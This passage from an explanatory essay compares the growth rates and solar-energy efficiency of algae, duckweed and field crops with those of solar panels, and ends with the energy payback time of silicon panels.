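| *Picochlorum celeri* | 1,000 or more | Seawater medium | About 2 hours |
| *Synechococcus* PCC 7942 | As for UTEX 2973 | Similar to UTEX 2973 at 38 °C | 4.1 hours |
| *Synechocystis* | Not given | Extra CO₂ | 5–6 hours |
| *Synechocystis* | 150 | 5% CO₂ | 13 hours* |
| *Picochlorum* species | 200 | Shaken flasks | 30 hours* |
| *Lemna gibba*, fastest clone | 243 | Laboratory | 30 hours* |
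| *Lemna gibba*, slowest clone | 100 | Laboratory | 46 hours* |
| Duckweeds, 39 clones | Not given | Standardised laboratory conditions | 1.3–4.5 days |
| Atacama rock cyanobacteria | Not given | Nutrient medium | 2.9–4.1 days* |
| Rice | Not given | Not given | 11 days* |

The rice figure looks like an average over much of the season. A grain of rice weighing about 25 milligrams must double ten times to become a 25-gram plant, or once every 9 to 18 days over the 90 to 180 days that rice needs before harvest. Doubling every day would turn the grain into 27 tonnes of rice in a month.

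Seedlings grow faster than that. For a rough estimate, suppose a seedling has 40 grams of leaf per square metre of leaf area, and the same mass again in stem and roots. If each square metre of leaf adds 26 grams a day, the same output as the 3% alga in the doubling-time example, the seedling grows by about a third a day and doubles in just over two days. At half that output, it takes four days. Seedlings of fast-growing crops typically double in two to four days when they have plenty of light and nutrients. They slow down as they put more of their mass into stems and their leaves start to shade each other. A mature stand that holds a kilogram per square metre and adds 20 grams a day needs 50 days to double.

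A duckweed avoids most of this because it has no stem and hardly any root. *Survival Strategies of Duckweeds, the World’s Smallest Angiosperms* (Ziegler, Appenroth and Sree, 2023) describes the plant as mainly photosynthetic tissue that uses its sugar to make more of the same. Without its stem and roots, the imaginary seedling would double in half the time, about 26 hours, which is close to the duckweed record. But duckweed needs open water to spread across, and once its fronds cover the surface, it has the same problem as any other crop.

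So the common statement is about right for a few duckweed clones on uncrowded water. Many microalgae double much faster than that, and field crops are far slower, even as seedlings.

### From exponential to linear growth

All the two-hour figures are for cells that get plenty of light, but cells in a growing culture soon shade each other. If each layer of 5 g/m² of cells absorbs 40% of the light that reaches it, the fourth layer receives only 22% of the light at the surface. Once the culture absorbs nearly all the light, its growth becomes linear, like that of the alga left on its original square metre.

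Take an alga that can double in 6 hours, roughly as fast as *Synechocystis* with extra carbon dioxide. It starts at 5 g/m², and the sunlight on its square metre can support at most 26 grams of new biomass a day. A 6-hour doubling time means a growth rate of 2.77 per day, so the culture reaches the limit when

2.77 × standing biomass = 26 g/m² per day

which is at 9.4 g/m². It gets there in less than five and a half hours, before its first doubling is complete.

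| Time | Biomass if cells never shaded each other (g/m²) | Biomass with the sunlight limit (g/m²) | Time to the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 6 hours |
| 12 hours | 20 | 16 | 15 hours |
| 1 day | 80 | 29 | 27 hours |
| 2 days | 1,280 | 55 | 2.1 days |
| 3 days | 20,480 | 81 | 3.1 days |
| 7 days | 1,340 tonnes | 185 | 7.1 days |

A real culture would make the change more gradually. At first it would lag slightly behind these figures, because a thin film lets some light through to the bottom. Respiration would also eventually slow the growth of a very dense culture.

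An alga that doubled faster would produce little more biomass. One that could double in two hours would have to add 42 g/m² a day at first, which exceeds the limit of 26 g/m² a day, so its growth would be linear from the start. After three days it would hold 83 g/m², less than 2 g/m² more than the alga that can double in six hours. A culture that can add 26 g/m² a day can keep doubling every two hours only while it holds less than about 3 g/m². At the 7% ceiling, it could do so up to about 7 g/m².

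*Picochlorum celeri* shows both regimes. At its fastest, it doubles in about two hours. *Picochlorum celeri as a model system for robust outdoor algal growth* reports an exceptional yield of more than 40 g/m² a day in laboratory photobioreactors (lit culture vessels) that imitated outdoor light. At 20 MJ/kg, that yield contains about 4.6% of the energy in the sunlight at a good site, although the simulated days may have been brighter than the average used here. Even at that yield, a culture holding 100 g/m² would need two and a half days to double.

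UTEX 2973 also did not sustain its record doubling time of 2.3 hours throughout Yu and colleagues' experiment. Over 16 hours, the culture's dry mass rose nearly sevenfold, from 0.13 to 0.87 grams per litre, which is an average doubling time of 5.8 hours. At the record rate, it would have multiplied more than a hundredfold. Shading can't be the only reason, because the slower strain, PCC 7942, fell short of its own best rate by about the same proportion, even though its culture had only reached 0.33 grams per litre. Perhaps both strains started slowly after the move to fresh medium.

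Measuring a cell's maximum growth rate therefore requires a dilute culture or a narrow vessel. Geffen and colleagues recommend both for work with intense light. They also ask experimenters to report the light inside the culture as well as the light that falls on it, because a reported intensity of 3,000 µmol may apply only to the cells next to the glass.

Steady light matters almost as much. Lamps running continuously at 500 µmol of photons per square metre per second deliver 43 moles per square metre in a day, compared with 35 for the average day in the United States that Melis used. Their light is at most about a fifth as intense as peak sunlight, so the cells waste a much smaller share of it than they would at noon outdoors. The cells also have no night to interrupt their growth. An alga that doubled every two hours in the light and did not grow in the dark would average one doubling every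 four hours over a day with twelve hours of light, before subtracting what it burned overnight.

Constant light can also hide a strain's weaknesses. Yu and colleagues deleted a gene that helps the cell dismantle its light-gathering antennae when nutrients run short. The mutant grew about as fast as the normal strain under constant light but more slowly in a day-night cycle, so the fastest strain under lamps might not be the fastest outdoors.

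### Fast growth and efficient growth

Because photosynthesis saturates, each extra bit of light adds less growth than the last, and efficiency peaks at a lower light level than growth does. (Efficiency also drops in very dim light, where respiration uses up most of what the cell captures.)

*Features of the Duckweed Lemna That Support Rapid Growth* describes an experiment in which researchers grew *Lemna gibba* for four days at either 50 or 1,000 µmol and tracked the area of its fronds, the leaf-like bodies that make up the plant. The doubling times did not differ significantly, so the plants in dim light produced roughly 20 times as much frond area per photon that reached them.

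The difference is smaller in energy terms because the plants in bright light carried more dry mass per unit of area, as *Growth and Nutritional Quality of Lemnaceae Viewed Comparatively* points out. The samples were also small, with seven cultures in dim light and three in bright light, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference in growth. *Growth and Essential Carotenoid Micronutrients in Lemna gibba* attributes the plant's strong growth at 50 µmol to plenty of chlorophyll and to thin fronds that barely shade each other.

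Other clones of *Lemna gibba* did grow faster with more light. In the comparison of clones, raising the light from 100 to 243 µmol increased growth by somewhat more than 10% on average, though one clone didn't respond at all. At the higher light, the plants got only about half as much growth from each photon on average. Plants usually respond this way, and this result is probably a better guide to plants in general than the flat response in the other experiment.

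*C. ohadii* gives up more efficiency to grow fast. Geffen and colleagues report that when researchers increased the light thirtyfold, its photosynthesis and growth rates more than doubled. Had they exactly doubled, each photon reaching the culture would have produced a fifteenth as much growth as before. The alga survives such light partly because it has very small antennae, the same trait that Melis wanted to breed into algae for ponds. It also appears to send electrons round a loop inside photosystem II instead of passing them on to make sugar. According to the review, this loop carries at least 90% of the electron flow in photosystem II. The loop protects the cell, but the energy in those electrons doesn't go into biomass.

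The fastest doubling time from one experiment therefore can't be combined with the highest efficiency from another. A grower who wants the most biomass from a pond keeps the culture dense enough to absorb nearly all the light, and accepts a doubling time of days. To get the fastest doubling time, a biologist keeps the culture thin and leaves much of the light unused.

### What the laboratory supplies

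The two-hour experiments show that a photosynthetic cell can rebuild all of its own machinery in two hours from carbon dioxide, water and salts. This result doesn't depend on where the light came from. But the doubling-time relation includes only energy that the collector gathers for itself, and much of the energy these cultures used came from outside.

The lamps use the most energy. Light at 500 µmol carries about 110 watts per square metre. If the lamps turn half of their electricity into usable light, they draw about 220 watts, while a panel with the 16% net efficiency assumed earlier averages 32 watts per square metre at a good site. One square metre of UTEX 2973 would then need about 7 square metres of panels to light it, and *C. ohadii* at 3,000 µmol would need about 40. Growing the cells in sunlight removes the need for lamps and their panels, but the light then peaks at noon and is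 absent at night.

Carbon dioxide at 3% is about 70 times as concentrated as in ordinary air. It suppresses photorespiration and saves the cell most of the work of gathering carbon, but someone has to capture or make the gas. Making the salts in the medium also takes energy. A fast-growing cell is roughly 8% nitrogen, and factories use around 35 to 40 MJ to fix each kilogram of nitrogen, so the fertiliser takes about 3 MJ per kilogram of biomass, which stores about 20 MJ. Pumps or shakers keep the cells moving through the light, and a thermostat holds them at 35 or 41 °C. Outdoors, a thin film in full sun might need cooling at noon and heating before dawn. A doubling time measured in a flask doesn't account for any of these inputs, or for the work of diluting the culture every few hours to keep it thin enough to double again.

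## Crops, algae ponds and solar panels outdoors

Over a full year, a typical farm crop stores less than 1% of the sunlight that falls on its field, and the best-documented algae ponds store a little under 2%. Solar panels now on sale convert about 18% to electricity after losses.

### Crops over a season

Slattery and Ort (2015), in *Photosynthetic energy conversion efficiency*, pooled 164 studies of crops grown with little stress. They expressed efficiency as a share of the photosynthetically active radiation the crop absorbed. This can be converted to a share of all sunlight by multiplying by 0.49, because about half of sunlight is usable, and by 0.90, because a full canopy absorbs about nine tenths of that.

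| Crop group | Share of absorbed usable light | Share of all sunlight on a full canopy |
|---|---|---|
| Biofuel crops | 4.9–6.6% | 2.2–2.9% |
| C4 food crops | 4.6–4.9% | 2.0–2.2% |
| C3 crops other than legumes | 3.6–4.1% | 1.6–1.8% |
| C3 legumes | 2.8–3.5% | 1.2–1.5% |

Reviews often give higher numbers. *Improving crop yield potential* puts current C3 and C4 crops at about 2% and 3% under favourable conditions, but it cites values that Yin and Struik calculated rather than measured from harvested crops. Those values already subtract the loss from bare ground. Without that loss, Yin and Struik expected 2.9% and 3.6%, so the crops in Slattery and Ort's survey reached only about 60% of what they thought good management could achieve. Some of the shortfall may be due to roots, which field researchers often leave in the soil.

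Crops are much more efficient in their best seasons than on average. Zhu and colleagues cite records over a full growing season of 2.4% for C3 crops and 3.7% for C4 crops, as a share of the sunlight the canopy intercepted. *Barley's Second Spring as a Model Organism for Chloroplast Research* gives the same 2.4% as the field value for a C3 crop such as barley, which wrongly suggests that this record is typical. According to Blankenship and colleagues, C3 crops have reached 3.5% and C4 crops 4.3% during the few weeks of fastest growth, about three quarters of their theoretical limits.

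### Crops over a year

Averaged over twelve months, efficiency is much lower. *Natural genetic variation in photosynthesis* gives the equation that crop scientists use to separate the causes:

yield = sunlight × share intercepted × efficiency of conversion × share harvested

A maize field in Iowa receives about 5,400 MJ of sunlight per square metre in a year, roughly 55% of it between early May and mid-September, while the crop is in the ground. The plants start as seedlings in bare soil, so their leaves intercept only part of that 55%, assumed here to be two thirds. At the 2.1% efficiency typical of C4 food crops, the field stores 0.55 × 0.67 × 2.1%, or about 0.8% of the year's sunlight.

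Harvest yields give a fairly similar result. A good Iowa crop produces about 2 kilograms of dry matter above ground per square metre, half of it grain. At 17 MJ/kg, this dry matter contains 34 MJ, or 0.6% of the year's sunlight. Including the roots would add a little. The grain alone contains about 0.3%.

Perennial grasses do better because they don't start from seed each spring and they stay green into autumn. *Miscanthus*, a tall C4 grass grown for fuel, has produced about 3 kilograms per square metre a year in Illinois trials, which stores roughly 1% of the energy in the sunlight. Blankenship and colleagues also say that crops in temperate and tropical zones seldom exceed 1% over a year. *Here comes the sun* puts the theoretical maximum for photosynthesis at about 5% and says that it typically reaches a fourth or a fifth of that, or about 1%.

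For the Iowa maize, the limited growing season and incomplete ground cover together cut efficiency by a factor of nearly three. Even a full canopy achieves only 2.1%, just over a third of the C4 ceiling of 6.0%. Much of this gap is due to light saturation, which the ceiling does not include. Carbon dioxide also runs short, because a dense stand of maize or soybean can lower the concentration among its leaves by 50 parts per million or more. Conditions also vary, even on well-kept plots. Slattery and Ort found that total sunlight and average temperature most often explained the largest part of the differences between studies.

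Those studies excluded most drought, nutrient shortages and disease, which also limit crops in ordinary fields. When a crop runs out of water, it closes its stomata and stops taking in carbon dioxide, even in bright sunlight. A crop short of nitrogen can't make enough Rubisco to use the light it absorbs.

Breeding has closed little of the gap. Slattery and Ort found that genetic improvement in conversion efficiency, where it occurred, was below 0.7% a year. Even at 0.7%, efficiency would take about a century to double. Breeders have mostly selected for the harvested part of the plant and raised yields by means other than conversion efficiency.

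### Algae ponds through the seasons

An algae pond should come closer to its theoretical maximum efficiency than a field does, because it has no seedlings or bare ground and its operator supplies the water, nutrients and carbon dioxide.

The best public record comes from Mesa, Arizona, where a consortium funded by the US Department of Energy has run outdoor ponds almost continuously since 2018. McGowen, Knoshaug and colleagues describe the first four years in *Outdoor annual algae productivity improvements at the pre-pilot scale through crop rotation* (2023). Each of the twelve ponds had a surface of 4.2 square metres and was usually 20 centimetres deep. A paddlewheel kept the water moving, and carbon dioxide bubbled in on demand during the day. One to three times a week, the operators harvested part of the culture and refilled the pond with fresh medium. They counted only the harvested biomass,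 minus its ash.

Average annual yields from the algae ponds rose from 11.6 grams per square metre per day in 2018 to 18.4 in 2020, mostly because the consortium found better strains for each season. They levelled off at 17.6 in 2021, and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) calculated 18.5 for 2022. *Algal Biomass Production via Open Pond Algae Farm Cultivation* (Klein, Davis and Wiatrowski, 2024) reported 16.7 for 2023, with yields down in every season. The programme's goal for 2030 is 25.

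To convert such a yield into an efficiency, multiply it by the energy in the biomass and divide by the sunlight. Mesa is sunnier than the "good site" used so far in this comparison and receives about 21 MJ per square metre on an average day. For 2023:

16.7 g × 20 kJ/g = 334 kJ, or 0.33 MJ

0.33 MJ ÷ 21 MJ = 1.6%

The next table does the same for two of the years that McGowen and colleagues report. The sunlight values are rounded averages for the Phoenix area, not measurements from the trial. Each year starts in September of the previous calendar year.

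| Season | Sunlight (MJ/m² per day) | Yield, 2020 (g/m² per day) | Efficiency | Yield, 2021 (g/m² per day) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 18 | 15.0 | 1.7% | 19.3 | 2.1% |
| Winter | 13 | 8.4 | 1.3% | 8.3 | 1.3% |
| Spring | 25 | 18.4 | 1.5% | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| Summer | 28 | 31.6 | 2.3% | 23.8 | 1.7% |
| Whole year | 21 | 18.4 | 1.8% | 17.6 | 1.7% |

In 2020 the winter yield was little more than a quarter of the summer yield, although winter brought nearly half as much sunlight. Cold probably explains most of the remaining difference, because the ponds were unheated. No single strain tolerated the full range of temperatures, so the operators grew *Monoraphidium minutum* in the cool months and *Picochlorum celeri*, a seawater alga that doubles in two hours under bright lamps, in the hot ones. *P. celeri* averaged 31 grams per square metre per day from June to September 2020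 and reached 36 in August, when it stored close to 3% of the energy in the sunlight.

The algae in these ponds doubled their biomass far more slowly than algae in laboratory flasks do. The operators began harvesting at 0.3 to 0.5 grams per litre, which is 60 to 100 grams of biomass per square metre in water 20 centimetres deep. At 80 grams per square metre, the biomass would double in about 1.8 days at the summer yield of 2020 and in about 6.6 days at the winter yield.

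The annual averages are somewhat higher than a real farm could expect, because McGowen and colleagues used the best strain in each month, regardless of the kind of water it needed. A real farm would probably have only one kind. The best calendar year averaged 16.9 grams with brackish strains only and 18.6 grams with marine strains only.

### What goes wrong in a pond

In 2020 a new bacterial pest appeared at Mesa and attacked *Scenedesmus obliquus*, until then one of the most productive strains. The strain's summer and autumn yields fell by 23%, and its cultures crashed more often. *P. celeri* didn't crash in three years, and one run lasted 143 days, but diatoms (algae with glassy shells) kept invading its cultures. In late summer 2021 the operators restarted several ponds after diatoms made up more than about 10% of the cells.

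The summer yield of the alga *P. celeri* fell by almost a quarter between 2020 and 2021, and nobody knows why. July 2021 was cloudy and dusty, with 10 to 15% less light than in July 2020, and the nights were warmer, so the cells may have burned more of their reserves in the dark. But the largest drops, about 34%, came in August and September, when light and temperature were much closer to the previous year's.

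Nutrients also affect yield. In Kona, Hawaii, another group raised algae in enclosed vessels and moved them into open ponds of 400 square metres for harvest. Over four months, according to McGowen and colleagues, the diatom *Staurosira* produced 15.1 grams per square metre per day with little nitrogen and 23.9 with plenty. This is a problem for fuel producers, because scarce nitrogen also makes many algae accumulate oil.

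Bigger ponds have usually yielded less. At Roswell, New Mexico, an earlier government programme obtained up to 30 grams per square metre a day in ponds of 3 square metres, but seasonal yields of no more than 18 grams in ponds of 1,000 square metres. The large ponds reached 50 grams on single days, but their long-term average was about 10, or 1% of the sunlight. Sapphire Energy, which farmed algae in ponds of one to two acres, reported about 13 grams at the start of its 2014 season, 20 at the peak and 9 at the end. One later consortium found that results from 800-litre ponds carried over to ponds of 23,000 litres, so size alone may not explain the lower yields. Larger ponds are harder to mix, keep clean and restart.

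No company grows algae for fuel at commercial scale. Klein and colleagues base their cost estimates on a hypothetical farm with 5,000 acres of ponds on a 7,615-acre site, producing for 330 days a year. After losses in dewatering and storage, it delivers 24.3 tons of algae per acre of pond a year. Averaged over the calendar year, that is about 15 grams per square metre of pond per day, or just under 10 per square metre of the whole site. The farm would store about 0.9% of the sunlight that falls on its land, similar to a good perennial grass.

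Closed photobioreactors keep out most pests and give the grower more control. Blankenship and colleagues cite annual efficiencies of 3% for algae in these reactors, and perhaps 5 to 7% over short periods when gas bubbles keep the cells moving through the light. The short-term range is near the theoretical ceiling for algae, so it is not a good forecast of a year's production.

### The 43-gram pond

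Long, Fischer and colleagues at Texas A&M University reported an average yield of 43.3 grams per square metre per day from an outdoor open pond, more than twice the annual average at Mesa (*Machine learning-informed and synthetic biology-enabled semi-continuous algal cultivation to unleash renewable fuel*, 2022).

Researchers grew *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973, a cyanobacterium that can double in 1.9 hours at its fastest. They trained one machine-learning model to predict how light spreads through a culture and another to predict growth from that light. They then used both models to choose how dense the culture should be after each harvest, which was about 0.4 grams per litre for the pond. They also gave the cells a gene for making limonene, an oily compound found in citrus peel, which makes the cells stick together and sink once the bubbling stops. This makes it cheap to harvest the culture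 often enough to keep the cells from shading each other.

If the trial received about 19 MJ of sunlight a day, typical for that part of Texas in late September, the yield corresponds to 4.6% efficiency. This is possible in principle, since it is below the 7% that Melis's assumptions allow, although it is slightly above the 4.5% that Walker thought was the limit.

The pond, however, held only 30 litres and was 20 centimetres deep, so its surface was 0.15 square metres, about the size of an open magazine. A ring-shaped tank of those dimensions has roughly twice as much outer wall as water surface, so any light coming through the wall would raise the apparent yield. Earlier records come from similar vessels. McGowen and colleagues mention 40 grams a day over a whole summer in ponds of 0.35 square metres.

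A heater also kept the water at 40 °C, and the group bubbled in air with 5% carbon dioxide. They added 250 millilitres of water every two hours to replace what evaporated. If they did this day and night, evaporation removed about 48 MJ per square metre per day, more than twice the energy of the sunlight. The heater must then have supplied at least the 29 MJ difference, over 30 times the 0.87 MJ that the cells stored. A commercial pond could not operate this way, and without the heat this strain would have grown more slowly.

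Long and colleagues used 43.3 grams as the yearly average in their cost estimates because they reasoned that spring and autumn yields approximate the year's. At Mesa, this approximation holds to within about 10%. Their estimate is weaker because it relies on one short run in one autumn, while the Mesa data cover hundreds of days. The same pond yielded 58.1 grams indoors, under lamps meant to imitate a Texas summer. The lamps supplied 72 moles of photons per square metre per day, about twice what an average American day provides, so the efficiency was lower than outdoors, at roughly 3.5%.

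The trial shows that careful control of density can bring an alga close to its upper limit for a few days in a warm, nutrient-rich tank. If the outdoor culture restarted each day at 0.4 grams per litre, it was doubling about every 1.6 days, barely faster than *P. celeri* in the unheated summer ponds at Mesa.

### Plants and panels on one scale

These numbers are hard to compare with a solar panel's because manufacturers rate a panel by its electrical output at one moment under bright light, while agronomists rate a crop by the energy stored in its tissue over a season. Blankenship and colleagues tried to solve this problem in 2011.

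The eighteen scientists supposed that the panel powers an electrolyser, a device that splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, so that they would count only stored energy on both sides. They chose water-splitting, as in their theoretical comparison, because it stores almost the same energy per electron as making carbohydrate, and because companies already sold electrolysers with known efficiencies.

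They began with the 18% panels of the time. Over a year of changing sun angles a panel averages about 95% of its rated efficiency, and a good electrolyser keeps about 80% of the electricity:

0.18 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 14%

That assumes the panels produce exactly the voltage the electrolyser needs. Silicon panels wired in series usually don't, and the mismatch wastes another 20 to 30%, which leaves 10 to 11%.

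| | Share of sunlight stored |
|---|---|
| Panels and electrolyser, whole year | 10–11% |
| Algae in bioreactors, whole year | 3% |
| Crops, whole year | up to 1% |
| Algae, short periods | 5–7% |
| C4 crops, fastest growth | 4.3% |
| C3 crops, fastest growth | 3.5% |

Over a year, solar panels with an electrolyser are about ten times as efficient as crops at storing solar energy. Over short periods in good conditions, photosynthesis comes within a factor of two or three. The annual gap is wider mainly because a maize field stores no energy for more than half the year, while a panel is nearly as efficient in January as in July and benefits slightly from the cold.

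Two months after publishing the review, *Science* printed one letter about it, *Shedding Light on Solar Fuel Efficiencies* (2011). Hammarström, Winkler and colleagues agreed that the analysis was useful but objected to ranking technologies by a single number, which might favor some technologies too early and discourage other research. They pointed out that a fuel's combustion energy doesn't show how much work the fuel can do, or what it costs to process and store.

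The advantage of panels is even greater when the aim is electricity or motion, because an engine turns about a third of a fuel's energy into work. A maize field that stores 0.6% of the sunlight could therefore deliver 0.2% as work, compared with about 18% from a panel. Casey Handmer similarly puts the advantage of panels at about a hundredfold in a note to Clamons's essay. When the aim is food or carbon-based materials, biomass is much closer to the finished product than hydrogen is.

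Hammarström and colleagues also complained that the review, which compared plants with panels wired to a separate electrolyser, left out devices that make fuel directly from light without producing electricity or biomass on the way. They worked on such devices and expected fewer steps to mean lower losses and lower cost. They called building one the field's most important task.

Blankenship and colleagues had already written that the most efficient technology might not be the best choice, and that a fair comparison would need to cover the full life cycle. So the disagreement was more about emphasis and research funding than about the numbers. *Science* printed no reply with the letter, and none seems to have appeared later.

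The journal declined a sharper objection, *Photovoltaic hydrogen production efficiency*, in which Goreau (2011) accused the review of a fundamental error that greatly overstated the efficiency of electrolysis. Goreau quoted the sentence in which the review assumes no voltage mismatch, but the next sentence subtracts the loss from this mismatch, which lowers the efficiency from 14% to 10 or 11%.

### Panels and solar fuels since 2011

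The panels in that calculation are out of date. Most new panels on sale in 2025 were rated at 22 to 24% efficiency, and the best at just under 25%. That year the Chinese manufacturer LONGi announced laboratory efficiencies of 27.8% for a silicon cell and nearly 35% for a small tandem cell of silicon and perovskite, a family of cheap crystalline materials that absorb light. The tandem exceeds the limit of about 32% for any single-junction cell. Its developers still have to show that perovskites can survive decades of sun and rain, as silicon does.

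After the one-fifth outdoor loss assumed earlier, a panel rated at 23% converts about 18% of the year's sunlight into electricity. The rows also need gaps so that they don't shade each other. If panels cover 40% of the ground, the solar farm converts about 7% of the sunlight on its land. The comparable figure for the whole site of the imaginary algae farm is 0.9%.

Modern power electronics remove most of the voltage mismatch. The electrolyser now receives 18% of the solar energy and converts three quarters of that, or about 14% of the total, to hydrogen. The gain over Blankenship and colleagues' 10 to 11% looks small compared with the improvement in panels because they didn't subtract losses such as those from dust and wiring.

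Making hydrogen from sunlight can be far more efficient under special conditions. In 2016 researchers at Stanford University connected a triple-junction solar cell to two electrolysers and stored an average of 30% of the light's energy as hydrogen over a 48-hour run. They used concentrated light and a type of cell too expensive for ordinary solar farms.

The direct devices that Hammarström and colleagues hoped for have had mixed results. In 2023 a group at Rice University reported an efficiency of 20.8% for a small perovskite device that splits water. The simplest design is a sheet coated with a light-absorbing powder, under a thin layer of water. In 2021 Japanese researchers described a 100-square-metre outdoor array of these sheets, which ran for months but reached an efficiency of at most 0.76%, about the same as a maize field. Direct conversion has fewer steps, but one material has to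 absorb light, separate charges, drive the chemistry and survive in water. So far, a solar panel with a separate electrolyser works best outdoors.

### Feeding microbes and plants on solar electricity

To produce food or tissue rather than just hydrogen, several groups have fed the products of solar electricity to living cells. The panels replace the light-gathering half of photosynthesis, and the cells carry out the other half.

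At Harvard University in 2016, Chong Liu, Daniel Nocera and colleagues put water-splitting electrodes into a vessel of *Ralstonia eutropha*, a bacterium that lives on hydrogen and carbon dioxide. The bacteria stored about half of the electrical energy in biomass or alcohols. The researchers calculated that, with an 18% efficient solar panel, the system would store roughly 10% of the energy in sunlight, ten times the share a good crop stores over a year. They supplied the carbon dioxide, measured the step from electricity to biomass and multiplied the result by the panel's rating, so the 10% figure leaves out the panel's outdoor losses.

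In 2022, a team at the University of California, Riverside, and the University of Delaware used electricity to turn carbon dioxide into acetate, the main ingredient of vinegar. Algae, yeast and mushroom-producing fungi grew on the acetate in darkness. The team estimated that growing algae this way with electricity from solar panels would use sunlight about four times as efficiently as photosynthesis does. Lettuce, rice and several other crops took carbon from acetate into their tissues, but this does not show that they can be grown without light.

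In 2021, Dorian Leger and colleagues modelled a complete protein factory, including the energy needed to capture carbon dioxide and process the cells. They found that solar panels and bacteria could produce over ten times as much protein per unit of land as any staple crop, and at least twice as many calories. The calorie advantage is much smaller than Harvard's 10% figure would suggest, partly because their model includes the energy used in more of the steps.

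In all of these systems, only the living part copies itself. Bacteria fed on hydrogen in a tank can double in hours, but only if somebody has already built enough panels and electrolysers to supply the hydrogen.

### What each efficiency leaves out

A plant's efficiency is a net figure because it is based on biomass, which is what remains after the plant has used energy through respiration to build and maintain itself. A solar panel's efficiency is a gross figure, since it counts the electricity produced without subtracting the energy needed to make or replace the panel.

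A solar panel is several times as efficient as a crop, whether or not the comparison deducts the energy used to make the panel and the energy the crop burns in respiration. Suppose a panel takes one year to generate as much energy as was used to make it and lasts 25 years. Replacing it then uses 4% of its lifetime output, which lowers its efficiency from 18% to a little over 17%. If respiration burns 30 to 60% of the energy a crop captures, a crop that stores 1% of the sunlight must have captured between 1.4 and 2.5%.

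What these efficiency figures include matters more for growth. The 1% that a plant stores is mostly new plant tissue, some of it leaf that can capture more light. A panel's 18% is electricity, which still has to be used to manufacture new panels, and an industry that doubles every year has to use far more of its output for this than the 4% that maintains a constant stock. Blankenship and colleagues note that panels cannot replicate themselves and that replication might be counted as an advantage of photosynthesis. They add that it brings constraints, because the photosynthetic machinery has to work inside a living organism and is shaped by its evolutionary history.

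The plant's figure also leaves out whatever the farmer provides. In *Photosynthetic Constraints on Fuel from Microbes*, Cotton, Douglass and colleagues (2015) say that a basic requirement of a photosynthetic fuel is that it return more energy than the fossil energy spent on producing it, and that biofuels don't always meet this requirement.

Harvesting alone can take most of an algae pond's energy output. Long and colleagues cite 1.4 kilowatt-hours, or 5 MJ, per cubic metre for separating algae from water in a centrifuge. At 0.4 grams per litre, a cubic metre of their pond holds 400 grams of cells containing about 8 MJ, so the centrifuge would use more than 60% of that energy. Letting the cells sink first uses about 0.1 kilowatt-hours, or less than 5%. Stirring also takes energy. Each paddlewheel at Mesa has a motor rated at a third of a horsepower, about 250 watts, while the algae in its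 pond store energy at an average rate of 17 watts. The motors run well below their rating, and a commercial farm would stir far more efficiently, but a research pond with a reported efficiency of 1.7% can easily use more energy than it captures.

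## How long solar panels take to repay the energy that made them

Today's solar panels repay the energy that made them in about a year. If energy were the only limit, a stock of these panels could double in seven to nine months. World solar capacity actually takes two to three years to double. A 2026 estimate suggests that a fully automated economy running on today's panels could double in about 17 months.

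### From quartz to a working panel

A life-cycle study lists everything that goes into a solar installation and adds up the energy needed to produce each item. Most studies cover silicon panels, which made up about 98% of world production in 2024.

The silicon starts as quartz, which an arc furnace reduces with coal and wood chips at nearly 2,000 °C. The crude product contains about 1% impurities, so a chemical plant turns it into a volatile liquid, distils the liquid, and deposits pure silicon from the vapour onto glowing rods over several days. Another plant melts this silicon at 1,414 °C and slowly pulls a single crystal from the melt. Diamond-coated wires saw the crystal into wafers 140 micrometres thick, which a cell factory turns into solar cells by adding impurities, coatings and metal contacts.

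Much of the silicon produced for a solar panel never ends up in it. Philipps and Warmuth (2025), in *Photovoltaics Report*, a regular survey from Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems, give 3.15 grams of crude silicon and 2.1 grams of pure silicon per watt of panel output under standard test light of 1,000 W/m². For a 22% efficient panel, that is about 690 grams of crude silicon and 460 grams of pure silicon per square metre. The finished wafers weigh about 330 grams, and most of the remaining 130 grams or so of pure silicon is lost as sawdust and offcuts.

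The table gives a rough energy budget for one square metre of such a panel in a ground-mounted solar farm. Its figures are typical masses multiplied by typical industrial energy use per unit mass, counting a joule of electricity the same as a joule of fuel.

| Item | Energy (MJ/m²) |
|---|---|
| Making and purifying silicon | 160 |
| Growing crystals and sawing wafers | 65 |
| Making cells | 50 |
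| Glass, 8 kg | 110 |
| Aluminium frame, 1.5 kg | 115 |
| Plastic layers and assembly | 80 |
| Steel mounting, 8 kg | 160 |
| Inverters, transformers and cables | 70 |
| Total | 810 |

At a site that averages 200 W/m² of sunlight, the panel would repay 810 MJ in about nine months. A full inventory gives a higher total because it includes hundreds of smaller items, such as silver, process chemicals, freight and factory heating.

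The silicon and cells account for only a third of this total. Glass, aluminium and steel account for nearly half, mostly because the panel has to survive wind and hail for decades. Even if the silicon and cells took no energy to make, the payback time would still be about six months.

### Counting electricity and fuel

Some of the energy in the budget is electricity and some is fuel, so a life-cycle study has to convert one into the other. The guidelines of the International Energy Agency's photovoltaic programme, IEA PVPS, convert everything into fuel:

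payback time = energy to make, install and dispose of the system / (yearly output ÷ grid efficiency − energy to run the system)

Grid efficiency is the share of fuel energy that a country's power stations turn into electricity. Dividing the panel's output by this share gives the fuel energy those stations would have needed to generate the same electricity.

Suppose a square metre of panel takes 600 MJ of electricity and 400 MJ of fuel to make, and generates 1,000 MJ of electricity a year. If the grid is one-third efficient, the 600 MJ of electricity counts as 1,800 MJ of fuel, and the panel's yearly output counts as 3,000 MJ. The payback time is 2,200 / 3,000, or 0.73 years. Adding the electricity and fuel without conversion gives 1,000 / 1,000, or one year. Mistakenly converting only the energy used to make the panel gives 2,200 / 1,000, or 2.2 years.

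For an industry that runs entirely on its own panels, the payback time depends on what the fuel was used for. An electric truck needs about a third as much energy as a diesel truck. If all 400 MJ of fuel was diesel for trucks, about 133 MJ of electricity could replace it, and the payback time would be 0.73 years. An electric furnace needs nearly as much energy as a gas furnace, so if the fuel was used for heat, the payback time would be close to one year. Life-cycle studies that convert everything into fuel therefore tend to slightly underestimate the payback time for a self-powered industry.

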